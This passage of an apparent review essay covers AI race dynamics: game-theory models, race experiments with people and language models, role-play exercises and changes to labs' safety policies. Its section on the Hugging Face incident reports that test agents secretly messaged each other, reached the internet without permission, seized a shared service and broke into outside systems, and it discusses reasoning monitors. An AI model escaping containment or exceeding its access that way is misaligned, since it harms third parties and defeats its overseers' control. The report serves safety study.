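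With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example at 0.9, where both equilibria exist. One firm starts at the safety threshold and the other slightly behind. With the same danger and technology, the outcome depends only on the firms' expectations. If the leader expects its rival to catch up and then pace, it slows down and both stay safe. If it expects the rival to race forever, it races at once, because racing is worth 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits, only about 1.5 percent more than the 0.3396 from slowing down until the rival draws level.

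In this model, if the hazard is constant and above zero, however low, a race that never stops will eventually end in disaster. The firms accept this because they discount distant profits and earn high ones in the meantime. They also count only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

Faster safety research favours pacing because it raises the speed at which firms can advance without any risk. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, firms that advance at the speed of safety no longer give up much growth, so the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. This contrasts with the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues described, in which rivals respond to a safer technology by using it sooner.

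Pacing also has to start early enough. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader would have to go through a long and dangerous pause while its rival caught up, so it prefers to keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know where the threshold is. Real developers don't know how much capability their safety methods can handle, and they may disagree about whether they have already exceeded it.

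### Why secret progress makes pacing harder

AI companies usually finish a model some time before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay by assuming that a new system produces profits, danger and public evidence of progress only after a lag L. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret for that long. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead of L(1 − g), which it never loses if both then race at full speed.

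The threat of a race holds firms back only if the race would start soon enough to make cheating unprofitable. Firms cannot sustain pacing below the lower cutoff, however short the lag in detecting cheating, but above the upper cutoff they can sustain it at any lag because racing is too dangerous to be worth it. Secrecy matters between the cutoffs, where firms need to detect cheating sooner if the hazard is lower. With a constant hazard and the same example values, pacing survives a lag of up to about 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6, and about 0.6 units when it is 0.9.

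Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their unreleased systems. In their model, a firm would choose to do this because a rival that can see it holding back has less reason to race.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the size of the danger. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The AGI is worth V and works safely with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. The player who deploys first, the leader, also pays a cost I, and the other player, the follower, gets a share S of the value if all goes well. Their payoffs are:

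- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it does not affect the choice between them. The player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/[(1 − 2S)π], and a larger disaster does nothing to discourage deployment.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the AGI is worth 40, deployment costs 10, and there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs each player 200. The leader can expect 32 − 40 − 10, or −18, and the follower −40. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. If the disaster cost each player 2,000 instead, the leader could expect −378 and the follower −400, so leading would still be better by 22.

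Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of AGI values in which players deploy at an expected loss. A worse catastrophe widens this region. With a disaster cost of 200, it runs from 12.5 to 62.5, and with a cost of 2,000, it runs from 12.5 to 512.5.

The result gets worse if each player believes that it is the more careful one, though they can't both be right. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. With a disaster cost of 200, deploying first seems to reduce its expected damage by 20, which is more than the deployment cost of 10. It would therefore deploy even an AGI worth nothing, to keep its rival from going first.

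Tan's conclusion differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because their models treat waiting differently. In Tan's model, π improves with time spent on safety research, but a player chooses between leading and following at the same date. If the player declines to deploy, its rival launches at that date with the same chance of disaster. Waiting doesn't make the launch safer, so the danger gives the player no reason to wait.

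In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's own capabilities create the danger, and its rival needs time to catch up. A leader that slows down at the threshold prevents any risk until the rival overtakes it, so the hazard still affects its choice. The illustrative table at the start shows the same contrast. When the rival is certain to race, p cancels out and racing is always better, which is Tan's result. But p affects the choice when the rival might hold back or when each racer adds its own risk.

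Which assumption is better depends on how close the rivals are. If a competitor is about to release a finished system, waiting achieves little and Tan's model fits well. If the competitor is a year behind, the leader can use much of that year for safety work. Tan similarly accepts that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could go back to weighing the costs and benefits of deployment itself. The pressure to go first would return as the rival came close.

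Tan argues that the RAND game describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival accelerates by default. The distinction is fair, but treating acceleration as the default assumes much of the answer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that are already racing can still slow down, because each firm's speed depends on what it expects from the other.

The model includes ways to make the leader account for the danger. A regulator could require the leader to post a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to match the loss to both players, and Tan admits that nobody could post enough to cover global ruin. Rivals could also agree to share the prize. In the example with a disaster cost of 200, guaranteeing the follower 44 percent of the prize would stop the leader from deploying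 until the AGI was worth its full expected cost to both players. The necessary share approaches half as the disaster cost grows. A state that wants to dominate its rival is unlikely to promise it half the benefits, and the rival would have to believe the promise.

### How fast three laboratories would go

Gan tries to quantify the difference between racing and keeping to an agreed pace. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. If any of them causes a catastrophe, all three lose their stakes. A lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

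The main inputs are judgements, not measurements. Gan takes the 18 months that takeoff lasts at full speed, and the 75 percent probability of catastrophe that goes with it, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that labs at full speed spend half their computing power on capability research, and then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose exactly this share. The model therefore doesn't predict that a race would take 18 months or go wrong three times in four. It calculates how things would change under other arrangements if those figures were right:

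| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may delay takeoff by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

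The common rule in the last row is the pace that would maximise the labs' joint payoff. The labs would choose it in their own interest, since the model leaves out harm to everyone else and benefits to customers. It lengthens takeoff to nearly six years and almost stops capability research. Progress continues with so little research because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that AI increasingly helps with the research. Governments seem more likely to accept the rule with a 12-month limit, but it leaves the risk close to 50%.

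Besides ordinary impatience, racing labs go faster because each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds and each wants to beat the others to the prize. Gan measures the combined effect by how much accumulated hazard must fall for a lab to accept one more month of delay. A reduction of 0.0025 is enough under a common rule, but a racing lab requires 0.083, of which 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

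The contest's share of the extra danger is harder to determine. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The two forces multiply each other, so whichever is removed first accounts for most of the drop. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

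Restraint by one lab lowers the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If a single lab cuts the share of its computing power that it uses for research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of the one achieved when the rule binds all three. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

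This last result depends on each lab choosing a fixed research share, so labs cannot retaliate when they see a rival break its promise. The ability to do so sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate case. Gan acknowledges that labs able to respond to one another might settle on a different speed. The calibration is therefore better evidence that one lab can do little alone than that a voluntary agreement must fail.

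Requiring more safety work doesn't remove the incentive to race. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, racing labs would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent by using less to serve customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 53.6 percent, but it would be 4.1 percent if a common rule also set the share they spent on research. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no limit on speed, to reduce the danger without slowing the race.

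Publishing every capability finding immediately, the extreme case, would remove both forces. In Gan's calibration, which leaves out foreign competitors, the labs would then cut their average research to 0.06 percent, the same level as under the common rule.

Gan also runs a lower-risk case, in which racing at full speed has a 25 percent probability of catastrophe. The common rule reduces this to 3.8 percent, a gap of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the higher-risk case. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the smaller gap if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if Gan removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so the labs' disregard for the hazard they impose on each other is the larger cause.

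The assumed 50 percent research share cannot be an equilibrium, however strong the contest, if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent or takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month saved avoids more exposure to dangerous systems. With a takeoff of 9 months, labs at the 50 percent share would still raise the total risk by speeding up, because safety research would have less time, but each further month saved would add less risk than the one before. A lab whose rivals put half their computing power into research would then do better either to slow almost to a stop or to race as fast as it could.

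## Experiments in which people and language models play AI races

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 tested how players behave in an AI race, whereas mathematical models calculate what rivals would do if they followed their incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the evolutionary race model into a game for paid volunteers. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) then had language models play the same game.

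### The rules of the race

Each player runs a company racing one other company. In every round, both players choose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. The players also earn points each round. Each earns 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 points and the Safe player earns 0.6.

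The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the average is nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split them. The winner then risks a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race, including the prize. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent set before the race. If players tie, the setback is drawn separately for each. A losing player faces no risk of a setback, however often it chose Unsafe.

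Here is an invented race that ends after five rounds, with a maximum risk of 60 percent:

| Round | A chooses | B chooses | A earns | B earns | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 |

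A wins by half a step and has 108.4 points. It chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so it has a 36 percent chance of losing all its points, and its expected payoff is 69.4. B keeps its 6.6 points. If A had chosen Safe in round 4, the race would have ended in a tie and A's risk would have fallen to 24 percent. Its expected payoff would also have fallen, to 43.3, because it would have shared the prize. Two players who chose Safe throughout would have received 55 points each for certain.

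Whether racing is worth it depends on the maximum risk. For players who never change their choice, the formulas of Fernández Domingos and Han give these average payoffs:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe earns a higher payoff whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so there is no dilemma. At 60 and 90 percent, these two fixed strategies form a trust dilemma, in which each player does best by matching the other.

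Players who can change their choice between rounds have another reason to play Unsafe, because one Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. Always playing Safe is therefore never an equilibrium in the version of the game that also lets players copy each other's last move.

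### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and 340 finished the experiment. Their average age was about 28, and more than half came from South Africa or Poland. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their decisions. The 100-point prize was worth £2.

Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. The comparison planned in advance was between the two higher levels, and there was almost no difference between them (Cohen's d, a standard measure of the size of a difference, was −0.03, and 0.2 counts as small).

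The gap between the lowest level and the other two is larger, with a d of about 0.3, but there are reasons to be wary of it. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, after the first players did not behave as their model predicted. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality and other characteristics and allowed for the link between decisions in the same pair.

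The evolutionary model predicted people's choices poorly. In its main version, as reconstructed by Pham and colleagues, players should choose Unsafe 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk level, 98 percent at the middle level and 2 percent at the highest. People chose Unsafe less often than predicted at the first two levels and much more often at the third, where two players who always chose Unsafe would have lost almost everything. The version that came closest to the human data had players respond only weakly to differences in payoff and often try strategies at random.

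The rival's previous move mattered more than the level of risk. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. The size of this effect depends on the analysis. The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance gives each pair of players its own baseline level of recklessness. For a player who had just chosen Safe in an even race, it puts the increase in odds at only about a third, which narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. But the experimenters matched partners at random, so a pair may have become reckless because its members reacted to each other early on.

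The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent. This estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. After a round in which both players chose Unsafe, the same coefficients imply the opposite pattern, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that averages over all situations also weakly suggests that the leader was more reckless.

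Choosing Unsafe puts players ahead in the first place. Pham and colleagues calculated from the same data that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Players who like to choose Unsafe will tend to be in front and to keep choosing it, which can hide any caution that a lead produces.

Before the race, every player also chose one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Pham and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.015) between this choice and reckless racing. This suggests that replacing bold leaders of AI companies with cautious ones might change less than one would hope, though a gamble over about a pound is a rough measure of a person's attitude to risk.

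Fernández Domingos and Han looked for effects of the rival's last move and of race position only after their planned hypotheses had failed, so both effects need to be tested in a new experiment. Individual choices were also hard to predict. Pham and colleagues trained a program to guess each choice from the previous moves, the gap between the players, the risk level and the round number, and it scored 54 percent on a measure where random guessing scores 50.

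### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had each of seven models play the two-player game against copies of itself. Most were small, cheap models such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but the seven also included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Sonnet 22 percent, Opus 33 percent and GPT-5.4 nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Human players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time.

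Five of the models have complete results for each level of risk, based on ten races per level. The figures are percentages of Unsafe choices, and those for people leave out the first round:

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.8 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 60% | 55.8 | 80.1 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 49.6 | 15.1 |
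| 90% | 56.4 | 69.9 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 56.7 | 14.5 |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while the two GPT models' choices hardly changed. Opus's choices changed the most, from Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk to almost never at the highest. Opus chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time overall, so it probably also avoided it mostly at the middle level, where the evolutionary model predicts that nearly everyone races.

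A model can match the human average without playing like people. GPT-5.4 nano came within two percentage points of that average, but the rival's last move, which best predicted human choices, did little to predict the model's. People's play also varied far more. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns and found human examples of all of them, whereas 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three, all consisting mostly of Safe moves. Using copies of one model to represent a population of decision-makers would therefore give misleadingly uniform results.

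The models were also easy to steer. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, with six levels from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious level to the most risk-taking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's usual rate is therefore weak evidence of what it would do for an employer who told it to win.

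It's not clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. Its rate of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third when Pham and colleagues retold the same game through different stories. The seven models in the main comparison may have understood the game better, but nobody has shown that their choices reflected an understanding of the risk.

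In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. These figures don't support the prediction that safety falls steadily as competitors are added, but they are only weak evidence against it, because adding players also changed the points available in each round.

### How much the games resemble the feared race

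The biggest difference is that a setback in the game harms only the player who suffers it, and losing the race removes the risk altogether. Coming second would not protect anyone from a global catastrophe. When the maximum risk in the game is 90 percent, a player facing a rival who always chooses Unsafe can do better by deliberately staying half a step behind. In a nine-round race, choosing Safe once and Unsafe afterwards earns 16.6 points without any risk, whereas choosing Unsafe from the start is worth 6.8.

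It is hard to say which way this biases the results. If a disaster harmed both players, coming second would no longer keep a player safe, which might make players more eager to win, as in Tan's model of the "suicide region". It might also make them more careful, because people often hesitate to harm others. A better test would give both players a substantial stake at the start and take both stakes away if either player caused a disaster. Even then, the stakes would be a few pounds, and the players would be individuals making quick decisions, without the boards, engineers, regulators or voters that constrain a company or a government.

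The experiment also had no group that played without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han kept the competition the same in every race and changed only the risk, so they cannot say how much of the recklessness came from competition. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points per round, which would have tempted some players even without a prize for finishing first.

Subject to those limits, the human results give some support to models in which each side's speed depends on what it expects from the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same two firms can end up racing or pacing, and a habit like the volunteers' of answering Unsafe with Unsafe could tip a pair either way. The results give weaker support to Stafford and colleagues' account of a laggard who gambles to catch up.

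The results counted against the idea that a large enough danger makes rivals hold back. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent had no effect, although in many of the models players become cautious somewhere in that range. This evidence is not decisive, because the danger was private and a single Unsafe move had only a small expected downside even at 90 percent. Still, the results suggest that governments should not count on danger alone to slow a race. The experiment with people did not vary the number of competitors, their hostility or what they knew about each other's abilities, so it did not test the predictions about those factors.

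### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

Role-play exercises include much of the detail that the race games leave out, but with less experimental control. In Intelligence Rising, the best-known of them, players act as the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They can compete, bargain and react to crises as the technology advances. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years.

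The facilitators saw races destabilise the simulated world. They also saw players repeatedly reach international agreements and then struggle to maintain them. Cybersecurity was often crucial, because a lead is worth much less if a rival can steal it. These observations fit the models in which cooperation is possible but depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

These are recurring patterns that the facilitators noticed, not measured rates of racing and cooperation. The people who reported the results also ran the games, and a facilitator can influence the ending by deciding how a crisis unfolds or whether a risky project succeeds. It would help to have independent observers code each game by rules fixed in advance, and to run versions of the game that differ only in how strongly the players compete.

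*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an early account of the exercise's design, lists educating people, raising awareness and promoting "shared visions for beneficial AI" among the aims, as well as exploring plausible futures. Those aims are reasonable for a workshop, but they make its outcomes harder to interpret. Players who come to learn about the dangers of an AI race know roughly what the game is about, so they may race because they think they are supposed to, or cooperate because they have understood the intended lesson. They also face no real consequences for choosing badly, such as losing an election or a company.

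In newer exercises at RAND, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the US president's most senior security advisers, and recommend a response to an AI crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports describe a scenario called Two Moonshots (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and four runs of another called Robot Insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). A third scenario, Viral Uplift, is closer to an arms race. In it, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The *Infinite Potential* report on Viral Uplift covers ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts.

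These participants are much closer to the people who would make such decisions than the Prolific volunteers were. But the race in Viral Uplift is scripted, and the players advise only one government. The exercise can show what officials might recommend once they believe that rivals are racing, and where the government lacks the means to respond, but not whether those rivals would have raced, because no one plays them with aims of their own. Simulated military crises raise a similar problem.

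## What competition has done to safety practice at AI companies

Players in a race game risk a few pounds at most, so evidence on whether real companies give up safety to keep pace with rivals has to come from the safety rules they publish, what they do under pressure and what their staff report. OpenAI and Anthropic both include provisions about competitors in their rules for dangerous systems. Both also held back training in 2026, although neither could be sure that its rivals would do the same.

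### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company will handle AI that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks how capable a system is in biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI. A system that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

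OpenAI reserved the right to relax these safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share evidence of this, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

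Two companies that both followed the last condition could not keep undercutting each other's safeguards. However, the least careful company could still set the standard for the others. Suppose the safeguards of three companies score 9, 8 and 2 on an invented scale. If the third releases a dangerous system, the first two could both drop to just above 2, provided they judged that this added little to the overall risk.

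That judgement is easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival's model already helps terrorists make a weapon, OpenAI protects few people by withholding the same help. But each system that might escape its makers' control adds to the chance of disaster, however many such systems already exist. OpenAI's clause covers all three kinds of ability, including AI self-improvement.

Competitors affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions too. When a group of company leaders advises on whether a system's safeguards are good enough, it takes into account the danger that other companies' systems already pose.

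When the framework came out, OpenAI publicly summarized the clause as "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. In 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected pressure from less careful rivals, but it does not show that the company has lowered a safeguard because of them.

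Anthropic went further and withdrew a promise to pause development. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI outgrew its safety procedures.

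Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February without the company's earlier promise to pause development. It relies instead on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review. According to *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This policy change is more clearly linked to rivalry than any other at a leading AI company, because Anthropic has publicly stated its motive. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost.

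There were other reasons besides rivalry. Anthropic presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. A board member argued for flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". That argument would be a reason to drop the pledge even without competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought "competitive pressures" was an oversimplified explanation but not a wrong one.

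The change may matter most for its effect on what others expect. As thezvi reported, many outsiders saw a broken commitment, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. If such expectations influence whether firms race, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, withdrawing the promise could make a race more likely even if Anthropic never weakened its safeguards.

Voluntary policies are also easy to rewrite. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026, and the latest still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Such policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI, and a company cannot drop a legal duty when a rival speeds up.

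### Shorter tests and guarded secrets

In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. OpenAI's framework from the same month partly fits these reports, because it calls for automated tests that suit "a faster cadence of model deployment", backed by occasional deeper checks.

OpenAI attributed the faster pace to reasoning methods, which can produce better models with less new training. Competition may have made the company more eager to release each improvement immediately, but that is conjecture. Although faster tests are not necessarily worse, the automated ones measure stand-ins for dangerous abilities, so OpenAI needs the slower checks to confirm that the automated tests work.

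The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks most closely. Fortune reported that OpenAI no longer required testing for AI's potential to spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, a reason unrelated to competitors. Because companies can have other reasons to loosen their rules, a loosened rule is not necessarily an effect of the race.

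Competition more directly affects what companies are willing to share. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

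The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had warned colleagues about new designs that might speed up progress but make AI harder to understand or control. They published a letter in their defence, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

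The dispute does reveal a trade-off that could set off a race to the bottom. Today's reasoning models write out their working, which gives people a way to spot bad intentions. A company that switched to a faster design without readable working would gain on its rivals but lose this safeguard. OpenAI's research leaders agree with the three that preserving it requires an industry-wide commitment. Secrecy makes such a commitment harder to verify. Even Anthropic, which agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, excluded the design of its models because of the risk of leaks.

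Some staff have resigned in protest at the pace of AI development. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of rushing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. The Ukrainian outlet UA.News reported his departure in a Chinese-language article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Someone in his position knows more than an outsider, but his accusation is too general to show which tests, if any, a company skipped, or why.

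### The Hugging Face incident

More is known about the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI and METR both published investigations. OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It ran the models as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and gave them no direct internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

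OpenAI gives this sequence of events in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Exchanged messages during training and, by 26 May, reached the internet without permission | One team noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of a software service that many test runs shared | Traced an alert to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
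| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the intrusion, took the service offline, made fixes and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Got out through another flaw and broke into parts of Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19–21 July | Gained further access to OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert on 19 July, linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and announced this on 21 July |

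OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents that seldom gave up, and messages that drew other agents away from their work. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet 93 percent of the tasks mentioned on the agents' message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as one that a model had solved.

Training had also encouraged the behaviour by rewarding some agents that succeeded by probing the systems around them when a tool was missing or broken. This probing became more common during at least one training run. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but wrote that the scale of its training makes it hard to catch them all. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to both this finding and the missed signals.

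OpenAI did not list haste or competition among the causes, and METR's investigation did not identify them either. METR could hardly have found them, because its work did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. Its small team spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on what the agents did and why.

Haste would explain why staff let the test continue in June and why OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days after it found that agents had taken over the shared service. But ordinary error explains both decisions too, and a company with no rivals could have made the same mistakes. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. The tests it resumed were themselves a safety measure, meant to show what safeguards the models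 would need.

The strongest hint of a trade-off between speed and safety is the amount of computing power that monitoring takes. OpenAI has since extended the automated system that reads its models' reasoning and actions. It believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work uses. A lab with a fixed amount of computing power would have to cut that work by about a sixth to make room for monitoring, which is a real handicap if its rivals don't do the same.

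OpenAI says its monitoring was limited because it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. It does not say that it was trying to save computing power. The Decoder reported that, to settle such questions, METR has called for independent root-cause investigations in which researchers could interview staff and examine the models and their training data. The people who let the June test continue could say whether a deadline influenced them.

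### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August, after the break-in, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. It cited the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026).

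In February, Semafor had reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, were suggesting that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. That claim was too strong, because OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop for a few weeks without a law or an agreement. It is less clear whether a company can stop for long enough to make a difference.

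In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for independent evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to accepting independent evaluators even if other companies did not. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and Elon Musk of xAI also backed Amodei. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

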